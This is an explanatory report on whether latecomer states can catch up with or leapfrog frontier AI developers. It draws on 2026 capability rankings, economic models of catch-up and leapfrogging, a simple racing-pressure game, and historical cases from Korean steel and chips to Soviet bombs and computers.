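# Can Latecomer States Leapfrog into Frontier AI, and What Would It Do to the AI Race?

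## Who builds frontier AI, and what leapfrogging would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given date and the organisations that build them. The models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, work through a scientific problem and operate a computer for a user. As of late 2026, a few American companies build the best models. Chinese companies are some months behind, and dozens of other governments pay for data centres or models of their own. A latecomer is a state whose developers do not build frontier models. Catch-up means closing some or all of the gap to the frontier. Leapfrogging means passing the leader, usually by adopting a new technical approach first.

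Whether a model counts as frontier depends on the date, because the best models keep improving. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. A government that set out in 2023 to match GPT-4 and succeeded three years later would have a model far below the best.

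### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm sets these numbers by making small adjustments to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that use different inputs.

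Developers first gather text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and standardise the rest, which can take a lot of human labour. Pretraining then requires very large amounts of data and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). The model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular use.

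Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People can rate the outputs, or, for mathematics and code, a program can check them. The experts said this stage needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. At deployment, the developer connects the model to tools and safety filters and runs it for customers. Every answer uses compute, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more.

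For most of the past decade, progress came largely from bigger training runs. The same experts, whose evidence ends in December 2025, found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. A latecomer therefore has to pay for more than the chips for one large pretraining run. The experts estimated that developing a leading system from scratch already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

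A developer must also decide whether to keep a model's weights, its learned parameters, on its own servers and sell access, or to publish them as open weights that anyone can run and modify. This choice matters a great deal to other countries because customers of a closed model depend on the supplier every day, while anyone who has downloaded open weights needs only the hardware to run them.

### The order in late 2026

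*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which of them is ahead depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reported results on 206 very hard tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%.

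User preferences produce a different ranking. On Arena, people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Gemini 4 Carbon led there in the week to 22 November with a rating of 1527, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking. Fable 5.2 was seventh. The highest Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. On the usual rating formula, that 39-point gap means voters would pick Gemini's answer over Kimi's only about 56 times in 100. Hard tasks show which models are at the frontier much more clearly than many everyday requests do.

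Chinese developers, mainly Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, publish the weights of many of their models. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average, so writers disagree about how to classify China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) groups it with the United States as a "producer state", and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also counts both as places where companies develop frontier models. On the strict meaning of frontier, China is a latecomer, though by far the closest to the frontier. Middle powers, meaning economically or technically significant states other than the United States and China, are further behind.

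Britain is hard to classify. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's data list those models under both Britain and the United States. Because DeepMind's owner is American, Britain has frontier researchers but no British-owned frontier developer.

A follower's distance from the leader is usually measured as lag, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. For example, Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released on 28 April 2026, scored 142.5 on the index in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 on 17 December 2024, so the lag is a little over sixteen months. If it is measured instead from o1-mini of September 2024, the leading model just below Mistral's score, the lag is nineteen and a half months. The blogger scaling01 discusses this choice in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the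 US Frontier?* and prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines, which treats both sides alike but hides sudden breaks in the trend. Mistral's score could also be almost three points higher or lower, and the frontier has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so the lag could be off by more than two months. Companies also use some models internally before outsiders can test them, so a leader's real lead may be longer than the published one.

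### Using, building, matching, passing

Four outcomes often go under the single name of "having AI", and they differ enormously in cost.

**Using frontier AI** requires money and the supplier's permission. A ministry can buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra without employing any AI researchers. A country can also run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines, which removes the daily dependence on a supplier but usually means accepting a somewhat weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running an open model for government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting one to a national language costs single-digit millions. Many sovereign models, meaning models built with a government's backing so that the country does not depend on foreign ones, are adaptations of open models whose expensive pretraining was done elsewhere.

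**Building a competent model some way behind the frontier** means doing the pretraining at home. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a South Korean example, A.X K1. A consortium led by SK Telecom pretrained it from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. That is a small fraction of what a frontier run uses. Such models can still be useful. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes how the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, and got better translations of confidential documents than from one of Meta's models.

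This outcome also gets easier to achieve over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, reproducing a two-year-old model takes an eighth of the original compute, and cheaper chips reduce the cost further. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, but the leaders will have a newer one by then.

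**Matching the frontier** means having a model as capable as the best one at the same date, and staying there means doing it again every few months. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies probably cannot do this alone but could do it together. They estimate that pooled European and allied compute is likely to suffice for a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment. A coalition could therefore achieve its announced goal of equaling the best model and be a year behind again eighteen months later.

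**Passing the frontier** is the only one of the four that counts as leapfrogging. In discussions of economic development, the word can be used more loosely to mean skipping a stage, as when a country takes up mobile phones without having built many landlines. Such a country gets the newest technology sooner but does not overtake the firms that invented it. Similarly, a country that put frontier AI models into every school and hospital would gain a great deal but would still be a user. When Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, that is not leapfrogging either, because the leading country stays the same.

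### How states take part

Companies build frontier AI, mostly with private money. Woodward and Rogoyski report private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, and a single Anthropic funding round of $65 billion in May 2026. Governments elsewhere spend far less. CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, but the disclosed totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars per country outside a small group of big spenders led by the United Arab Emirates and Japan.

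States are still participants because they control things developers need. Data centres require land, permits and grid connections. Chip exports are subject to rules that the United States has tightened against China since October 2022, so a Chinese developer's plans depend on American licensing as well as its own budget.

In June 2026 the American government applied the same power to a service already in use. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Officials feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. General access to Fable returned on 1 July.

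Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski note that an executive order the same June set up a standing process for such reviews. Security agencies are thus becoming part of how a frontier model reaches the market, but they do not simply command the companies. America's lead in AI is held by private firms whose interests only partly overlap with their government's. Earlier in the year, for example, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

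Other governments took the shutdown as a warning. The French president said that Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Some months earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had argued that a state that adopts foreign frontier models gives the supplier's government leverage over it, while a state that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition, also predicts that countries that control their own AI will have an advantage over those that do not. If governments believe this, more of them will try to build frontier AI, whatever their odds of success.

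### Racing pressure

Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. A simple game with invented numbers shows how it works, though the result depends on those numbers.

Two developers, A and B, are equally close to an important new model. Each can release it at once or spend three months on safety tests. Coming first is worth 10 points. If they finish together, each has an even chance of coming first, worth an expected 5 points. The risk of a serious accident from an untested release lowers each developer's expected score by 3 points, whoever is responsible. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

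| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| **A skips the tests** | 7, −3 | −1, −1 |

A does better by skipping whether B tests (7 against 5) or skips (−1 against −3). B faces the same choice, so both skip and end with −1, though each would have had 5 if both had tested. This can happen even if neither is reckless or ill-informed. The outcome depends on the size of the harm relative to the prize. If the expected harm exceeded 5 points, half the prize, each side would test out of self-interest.

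If A is instead six months ahead, it can test for three months and still arrive first, so skipping the tests would only lose it 3 points. B can't win either way, so it has no reason to skip them, and both test. In this game, A has a reason to skip testing only when B's lag is shorter than the time testing takes, so the size of the lead matters for safety as well as for trade. Real developers choose repeatedly, know only roughly where their rivals stand, and may rush because they think a competitor is closer than it is.

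Woodward and Rogoyski see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability, while Abecassis and colleagues think a coalition could reach the frontier and perhaps move past it. Another state close behind could leave the leaders less time for safety work, but one that stays two years behind may change little. Open-weight models complicate both whether latecomers can catch up and what would happen if they did. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the best of these models trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, so governments and everyone else can have a model near the frontier without building one.

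## Economic models of catching up and overtaking

Economists have long asked whether a country that is years behind can catch up with the leader or overtake it. They first asked this about factories, railways and steel, and later about electronics. Some models explain why a follower can improve faster than the leader, and why this advantage runs out before the follower draws level. Others explain how a follower can take the lead, which usually requires a new technology that the leader has good reasons to ignore.

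### The advantages of backwardness

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) starts from Karl Marx's claim that advanced countries show less developed ones their own future. Gerschenkron called this a half-truth. Germany broadly followed England's path, but a country that industrialises late starts in a different position because it can buy or copy existing machines without paying for the inventors' failed attempts. Gerschenkron argued that in several important cases this made growth faster once it began.

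Late starters also organised industry differently. They needed large plants at once but had less private capital to build them, so they found other ways to finance them. In Germany, big investment banks collected the capital and helped direct the firms. In Russia, which was further behind, the state did this through taxation. The more backward the country, the more coercive these institutions were and the more they held down people's consumption to pay for investment. A latecomer can therefore sometimes find a substitute for something it lacks, though the substitute can impose hardship on its people.

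Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, points out that the argument covers only mature technologies, for which suppliers already sell standard equipment. A country that adopts them catches up with what the leader was doing some time ago. The country must also want to catch up. In later work on Austria-Hungary, the historian who made the argument described a state that had become suspicious of economic progress, and of railways in particular.

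### Social capability

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, restated the advantage of backwardness as a hypothesis about productivity. When a leading country replaces a ten-year-old machine that was the best available at purchase, it gains ten years of technical progress. A follower that replaces a machine of the same age, but whose design was already fifteen years out of date at purchase, gains twenty-five years of progress in one step. The further behind a country is, the larger these gains can be. They shrink as it modernises, so catching up tends to slow down.

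Abramovitz tested this on output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. Countries that started lower grew faster, in almost perfect order (the rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97). The 15 followers also converged on one another, with the standard deviation of their output per hour divided by the mean falling from 0.5 to 0.15. But on average they made no net gain on the leader, the United States, in more than a century.

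The sample is also biased in favour of the hypothesis because it contains only countries that had industrialised successfully by 1979. Abramovitz thought a wider set was unlikely to show the same pattern. He attributed the difference to "social capability", which covers technical competence, experience in running large enterprises, and financial and political institutions that can raise capital and allow change. A country has the most potential for rapid growth when its technology is backward and its social capability is high. Western Europe and Japan were in that position after 1945, when trade was also reopening and governments supported heavy investment, and they caught up exceptionally fast.

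Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it. This is a serious weakness, because people can easily conclude afterwards that any country that failed to catch up lacked it. The idea is useful for forecasting only if someone measures schooling, engineering experience or access to finance beforehand.

The leader's methods may not suit even a capable follower. American industry in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries advanced through very large-scale production that used a lot of capital and raw materials. A big country with plentiful land and minerals could use these methods much better than a small one with few resources. A follower therefore does better when the direction of technical progress suits its size and resources.

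Abramovitz acknowledged that none of this predicts a change of leader, although the United States overtook Britain during the period he covered. His paper suggested some possible reasons for such a change. A follower's social capability may grow as it catches up. A leader's factories, transport and power systems fit together but belong to many owners, so replacing one part with something better can mean rebuilding the others. Managers and interest groups may also defend arrangements that suited the old technology. But a leader that falls behind in one industry can start borrowing technology from its former followers.

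### Why a follower that only learns stays behind

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, combined skill and distance from the technological frontier in one equation. Their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted profitable new methods earlier because they could judge the technical literature for themselves. Less-educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether a neighbour made money. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of the correlation between education and early adoption might come from progressive families who could afford more schooling.

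Let T be the leader's level of technology, which grows at a steady rate λ, and A the follower's. The follower's education level is h, and Φ(h) is the speed at which people with that education close a gap. Then the follower's technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate:

growth of A = Φ × (T − A)/A

A follower that is far behind grows faster than the leader, so the gap narrows. But the narrower gap reduces the follower's growth, and this continues until both grow at the rate λ. From then on the proportional gap is constant. Its size comes from setting the follower's growth equal to λ:

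Φ × (T − A)/A = λ, so (T − A)/A = λ/Φ and A = T × Φ/(Φ + λ)

Let w be the lag in years. The leader's level w years ago was T × e^(−λw). Setting this equal to A gives

e^(−λw) = Φ/(Φ + λ), so w = ln(1 + λ/Φ)/λ

In a hypothetical case, the leader's technology grows continuously at 10% a year (λ = 0.1) and the follower closes the gap at a rate of 20% a year (Φ = 0.2). The leader starts at 100 and the follower at 20.

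| Year | Leader | Follower | Follower as share of leader | Lag | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 16.1 years | 80% |
| 5 | 165 | 93 | 56% | 5.8 years | 16% |
| 10 | 272 | 175 | 64% | 4.4 years | 11% |
| 20 | 739 | 492 | 67% | 4.1 years | 10% |

The follower gains quickly on the leader in the first five years, but the lag has almost stopped shrinking by year ten. In the long run, the follower stays at two-thirds of the leader's level, about four years behind. Extrapolating from the first five years would therefore wrongly predict that the follower soon overtakes the leader.

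If better education doubles Φ to 0.4, the long-run lag falls to 2.2 years and the follower reaches 80% of the leader's level. If the leader speeds up instead, with λ doubling to 0.2 while Φ stays at 0.2, the follower drops to half the leader's level, yet its lag falls from 4.1 years to 3.5 because each year of lag now represents more progress. The lag in years can therefore shrink while the gap in what the two countries' technologies can do widens.

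The follower never passes the leader in this version. If it caught up, T − A would be zero, so it would have nothing left to learn and its technology would stop improving. The leader's technology would keep improving, and the follower would immediately fall behind again. More skill shortens the lag, but the lag never reaches zero as long as the leader keeps advancing.

This conclusion depends on treating T as the leader's own technology. Nelson and Phelps defined T more broadly, as the level that would prevail if every known technique spread instantly, and simply assumed that it grew, so even the leading country can be behind T. Two countries with Φ at 0.4 and 0.2 would end up at 80% and 67% of T, whichever led at first. A better-educated follower can therefore overtake by learning faster if new knowledge is open to everyone, but learning from the leader is not enough if the leader produces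 the knowledge and uses it first.

A follower can also invent things itself. Later economists added this possibility, and a simple way to do so is to let the follower's own work raise its technology by a further g per year:

dA/dt = Φ × (T − A) + g × A

The long-run gap becomes (λ − g)/Φ. With g at 4% and the other numbers as in the table, the leader ends up 30% ahead instead of 50%, and the lag is 2.6 years. The follower overtakes the leader only if g is greater than λ, meaning that the follower improves faster through its own inventions than the leader does. This seems unlikely, since the leader usually has more money and experience.

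### When the leader's experience holds it back

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how a leading country can be overtaken without being lazy or mistaken. Its model has two countries with equal workforces, a leader called Britain and a follower called America. Both produce food equally well, and neither gets better at it. In manufacturing, the more a country has made with a given technology, the more its workers produce per hour. These gains are large at first and then tail off.

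Firms throughout the country share this experience. Engineers and workers learn much of what they know from one another, so no firm can keep what it learns to itself. That knowledge soon spreads to other firms in the country, but not abroad.

Consumers spend a fixed share μ of their income, more than half, on manufactures. If Britain makes all the manufactures and America all the food, British workers earn the share μ of world spending and American workers earn the rest, so the ratio of British to American wages is μ/(1 − μ). If consumers spend two-thirds on manufactures, British wages are twice American ones. British manufactures are still cheaper as long as Britain is more than twice as productive as America at making them. Because only Britain is gaining experience in manufacturing, its advantage keeps growing. If technology improved only in this gradual way, Britain would keep its lead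 permanently.

Then a new technology appears. It is better than the old one for people with equal experience of both, but nobody has used it yet. In an invented example, the leader's wage is $20 an hour, the follower's is $10, and labour is the only cost.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 10 units an hour, $2.00 each | 4 units an hour, $2.50 each |
| New technology at the start | 6 units an hour, $3.33 each | 6 units an hour, $1.67 each |

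If a firm in the leading country switched to the new technology, its cost would rise from $2.00 to $3.33 a unit. It might accept the loss if it could keep the later gains to itself, but its domestic rivals would learn everything it learned. Even if it expected every other firm to switch, it would do better to keep using the old technology until the others had brought down the new one's cost. Every firm has the same incentive to wait, so none switches first.

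The follower's firms can make the product for $1.67 and undercut the leader's $2.00. They switch. As they hire, the follower's wage rises to $12, at which point the two countries' costs are equal and both make manufactures. In general the follower adopts the new technology and the leader does not when

follower's wage/leader's wage < new technology's starting output/leader's output with the old < 1

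Here the three numbers are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.

The follower now becomes more productive as it gains experience with the new technology. Suppose the old technology can never yield more than 11 units an hour, while the new one can eventually yield 25. Once the follower passes 11, it is the more productive country and pays the higher wage. When it passes 22, twice the old leader's best, the two countries have fully swapped their original positions and the old leader makes only food. The old leader's firms don't switch even as wages there fall, because they pay the same wage whichever technology they use, and the old one still gives them 11 units an hour, compared with 6 from the new one. The new leader may later lose its position in the same way.

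Brezis and colleagues listed four conditions for this to happen, and small changes to the example show why each is necessary.

- **The wage gap must be large.** If the follower's wage were $14 instead of $10, its first units would cost $2.33. It could not compete and would never start learning.
- **The new technology must at first look worse to experienced producers.** If it gave everyone 12 units an hour from the first day, the leader's firms would adopt it immediately and the two countries would start level.
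- **Old experience must be of little use in the new technology.** If the leader's experience let it make 12 units an hour with the new technology while a beginner made 6, it would switch and take its lead with it.
- **The new technology must eventually be much better.** If it never gave more than 9 units an hour, the follower would win some sales but would remain less productive.

Each of the leader's firms acts sensibly, yet the country as a whole may lose. A government that foresaw this could pay firms to switch early, so leapfrogging is not automatic. In the example, the government would have to cover $1.33 a unit at first and know that the new technology would succeed.

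The assumption about learning matters just as much, because leapfrogging is most likely when knowledge spreads easily within a country and slowly between countries. A large firm that could keep its lessons to itself might accept years of losses to stay ahead. A leader that could hire the follower's engineers or buy one of its companies would get much of the experience without the early losses.

Some history fits the model. Brezis and colleagues cited estimates that Dutch income per person was about 50% higher than British income in 1700. The Dutch had profitable shipping, banking and trade, and cotton spinning held little attraction for them. The poorer English took it up, and by 1820 Britain was ahead. But other explanations, such as the build-up of interest groups in a rich country, fit the same figures. In 1993 the three economists also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United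 States, a view Abramovitz had described as widely held in 1986. Japan's income per person was much closer to America's by then than it had been in 1950, but Japan did not take the lead. The model explains how a change of leader can happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

### Entering early

Gerschenkron's latecomer waits until the equipment is mature and then buys it. In 1988 Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued that the best time to enter can be much earlier, when a technology has just appeared. Lee summarises their reasons. At that stage nobody makes specialised equipment, so firms produce small volumes on general-purpose machines and a newcomer does not need a huge plant to compete. The technology's performance is still unstable and no firm dominates. Established countries, unlike the newcomer, have also sunk money into the previous technology.

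Entry at this point requires little capital but a lot of knowledge. A latecomer needs people who can access the research and add to it, because no supplier will sell it a finished factory with instructions. It also cannot choose when the opportunity arises. Pérez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, argues that opportunities come from technological revolutions that start in the leading countries about every half-century, and that what a country can do with an opportunity depends on what it achieved in the previous phase.

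Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, studied how selected Korean industries had built up their technology. They distinguished three routes, which Lee later explained in terms of successive generations of a technology.

| Route | What the follower adopts | Attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | An old generation | Cheap, and owners are willing to sell it | Low productivity, so the follower can serve only the cheap end of the market |
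| Stage-skipping | The generation the leader uses now | The leader's productivity at lower wages | The owner may refuse to sell, or sue over patents |
| Path-creating | The next generation, before the leader | The highest long-run potential | Unreliable and expensive at first, and it may be the wrong choice |

Lee and Lim counted both stage-skipping and path-creating as leapfrogging. Under the stricter definition, which requires passing the leader, stage-skipping is a fast form of catch-up. It can make a follower's products cheaper than the leader's, but the follower and leader still use the same technology.

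Lee describes a "catch-up paradox", in which a firm that only imitates the leader cannot overtake it. The learning equation gives the same result. The problem gets worse when the leader defends its patents more aggressively as the follower gets closer. Path-creating avoids both problems but adds two risks. The follower may choose the wrong technology, because several candidates are usually available early on and most will lose. It may also fail to find customers for a product that is still expensive and unreliable. Followers can reduce the first risk by backing several candidates at once, as Korean firms did with digital television, and governments can reduce the second through purchases or subsidies.

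Research subsidies increase research only in firms that already know how to do it, so Lee advises the weakest firms to build their own laboratories and skills before they try to leapfrog.

### Three windows of opportunity

*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) distinguishes three "windows of opportunity" for latecomers to challenge an industry's leaders. A technological window opens when a new technology makes old experience less valuable, as when digital electronics replaced analogue. A demand window opens when a new group of customers appears, such as buyers of low-cost cars in India, or when a recession hurts established firms and makes entry cheaper. An institutional window opens when a government changes the rules or intervenes in an industry.

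A window of opportunity only gives the latecomer a chance. Its firms need the skills to respond and support from universities, banks and public policy. The leader can respond too, but often fails to, sometimes because success has made it complacent or because the institutions around it are slow to adapt. Lee and Malerba note that a leader can lose its place without making any obvious mistake.

In the standard model of catching up, a latecomer enters an industry with low costs, gradually gains market share, takes the lead when a window of opportunity opens, and eventually falls behind a newer challenger. Many countries never complete this cycle. Ireland's software industry, for example, began to catch up with America's but did not take the lead. Leaders sometimes adapt and stay ahead for a long time, share the lead with the newcomer, or lose it and win it back. In wine, France and Italy now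 share the lead with newer producers such as Australia and Chile.

Two features of this work make it less useful for prediction. Lee and Malerba judged leadership mainly by world market share, and a country can lead in sales without having the best technology. They also drew their evidence from six industries in which the leader had changed. These cases show what a successful overtaking looks like, but not how often a window opened and no latecomer took the lead. With three types of window to choose from, a historian can nearly always find one that opened shortly before a change of leader.

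### Conditions that can be tested in advance

The models are more informative if an observer checks their conditions before the outcome is known. A follower that meets only the first condition below can close much of the gap and then stay a steady distance behind the leader. The models together suggest that the other conditions should also hold for it to overtake.

1. **Capability.** The follower's own engineers can already reproduce the leader's recent work, and its institutions can finance production on the scale required.
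2. **A real break in technology.** A new approach exists in which experienced teams from the leading country do little better than beginners.
3. **A reason for the leader to wait.** The new approach gives the leader worse results today than its existing one, and neither its firms nor its government will pay to develop both.
4. **A way to survive the early losses.** Lower costs, a protected market or a subsidy lets the follower use the new approach while it is still inferior, and the approach suits the country's size and resources.
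5. **Large later gains.** The new approach improves quickly with use and can go well beyond the best that the old one can reach.
6. **Slow leakage.** The leader cannot copy the follower's experience, hire its experts or buy its firms quickly enough to recover.

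## Historical tests: Korean industry, the Soviet bomb and Soviet computers

Four well-known attempts to catch up show how well these conditions explain real outcomes. South Korea came to make steel more cheaply than the leading producers and later overtook the leaders in memory chips. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but it fell further and further behind in computers.

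### Korean steel

In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to invest in machinery instead of steel. Korea had no iron ore, little skilled labour and a small home market, and neighbouring Japan had Nippon Steel, the most efficient producer in the world. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that uses the case to argue for sovereign AI models, says that as a result the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan to the planned mill, the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO). The Korea Times (2011) reports that international lenders had rejected an earlier plan for a mill making 300,000 tons a year, partly because they doubted that Koreans could master the technology.

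The government went ahead with money and engineering help from Japan. According to *Against Comparative Advantage*, the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer in 1981. By 1985 POSCO's production costs were lower than Nippon Steel's and two-thirds lower than US Steel's. In 1986 US Steel formed a joint venture with POSCO to modernise a plant in California. By 1992 POSCO could make 20.8 million tons a year, about seventy times the output of the mill that lenders had thought too ambitious.

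The Bank was right about the ore and the capital, but it treated Korea's skills and costs as fixed. In a 1991 review it admitted that it had not expected Korea to change its comparative advantage.

POSCO met the first and fourth conditions for overtaking because it had capable engineers and a state that would pay until the mill was competitive. It did not need a break in technology, because steelmaking was mature and the leader was willing to help. POSCO passed Nippon Steel by making a standard product more cheaply. This works in steel because few buyers care whether the mill uses the newest methods.

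### Korean memory chips

Memory chips are a closer comparison with AI because the product kept improving. A DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chip holds the data a computer is working on, and each new generation typically held four times as much as the last. Samsung developed a 64K chip, which stores about 65,000 bits, in 1983, nine years after it entered the semiconductor business. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that this cut Samsung's lag behind American and Japanese firms from ten years to four. Samsung took another nine years and five generations of chips to close the remaining gap. It developed the world's first 64M chip in 1992, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam*.

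Samsung bought much of its early know-how. It licensed its 64K chip design from the American company Micron, got manufacturing technology from Sharp of Japan, and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. For the later 4M chip, the state research institute ETRI managed a joint national project and contributed experience from developing digital telephone exchanges. The Korean firms kept more freedom over their designs than members of Japan's joint chip projects did. *Institutions and Knowledge* (Kenney, 1998) cites research that treats this accumulation of knowledge as the central reason for Korea's success.

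Samsung also kept spending when the business was losing money. It built its first DRAM factory in six months, when two to three years was normal. Prices collapsed soon afterwards, in 1985, and Intel and other American producers left DRAM production. Samsung, which had other profitable companies in its group, continued to build plants for the next generations of chips. It could use their full capacity because it sold worldwide and did not depend on Korean demand. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan also helped by limiting how cheaply Japanese firms could sell abroad.

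The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Samsung became the world's largest memory-chip maker in 1993, with 10.8% of the market. Japanese firms had held more than 70% of ordinary DRAM sales until about 1990, but their share eventually fell to around 10%.

This is evidence that a latecomer can overtake the leaders without a break in technology. Samsung moved through the same chip generations as its rivals, but faster. In terms of the learning equation, its own improvements eventually outpaced the leaders'. Everyone knew roughly what the next product would be, so the contest depended heavily on investment and manufacturing skill.

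Korea's success also covered only part of the chip industry. Memory made up about 28% of world chip sales in 1994, and Korean firms were still behind in most of the rest. Kim (1996) found that they had reached the front in only a small range of products. Sales can also exaggerate a technical lead. In flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, Shin (2015) found that Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the market leader although Toshiba's ability to develop new chips seemed comparable.

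### The Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. It copied the American plutonium design, which spies at the Los Alamos laboratory had passed on.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, wrote that espionage let his researchers bypass many laborious phases of the work. The historian David Holloway believes it saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A more exact figure would require knowing how fast Soviet physicists would have found a working design on their own.

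Even with stolen documents, the Soviet Union had to mine uranium, build reactors to make plutonium and set up new industries in closed cities, with an economy that the war had wrecked. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Holloway's book on the programme, hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in the uranium mines and elsewhere, with an appalling safety record. The programme is an extreme case of the coercion that Gerschenkron saw in late industrialisers.

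The Soviet Union's 1949 test was catch-up because the United States had already had the atomic bomb for four years and had used the time to build more bombs and improve their designs. The Soviet hydrogen bomb owed much more to the country's own scientists, but the United States again tested one first.

A four-year lag matters less for atomic bombs than for most technologies, because a bomb that can destroy a city remains dangerous even if the other side has a better one. A fighter aircraft that is four years out of date, by contrast, may lose to a newer one. How much a lag matters for an AI model depends on what its owner wants to do with it.

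American officials also failed to predict the 1949 Soviet test. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that during the American monopoly, a crucial question for policy was how soon another country could build a bomb. Steury's *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* says the failure to predict the test was the main specific complaint against the CIA's analysis office, which the agency broke up in 1950.

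### Soviet computers

Soviet computing started close to the frontier. The MESM, the first computer of its type in continental Europe, began working in 1951, two years after its British counterpart (Goodman, 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). The lag then grew while the Soviet Union was still designing its own machines. Soviet leaders mainly wanted computers for scientific calculation, and the armed forces gave computing low priority. The country had nothing like the American office-machine companies, whose salesmen knew what ordinary businesses needed. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their most important model and its successor in about fifteen years.

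In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union's first attempt at such a family was hard to program and probably never reached 1,000 machines. In December 1967 Soviet officials announced another family, usually called Ryad. According to the CIA, the final decision to follow IBM's design apparently came in 1969, when five East European countries joined the project.

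Copying was understandable because a compatible machine could run software on which IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of working years. The engineers still had the difficult task of designing machines that obeyed the same instructions, using their own components rather than copies of IBM's. The first small batch went back for redesign within two months. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* judged the project to be at least three years behind schedule. Goodman concluded that the work took as long as IBM's original development and that the results were less reliable.

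| Soviet computer | Earlier counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| MESM, 1951 | EDSAC (Britain), 1949 | 2 years |
| M-220, 1964 | Philco S-2000 (United States), 1958 | 6 years |
| Ryad-1, early 1970s | IBM System/360 | 7–8 years |
| Ryad-2, late 1970s | IBM System/370 | 7–8 years |

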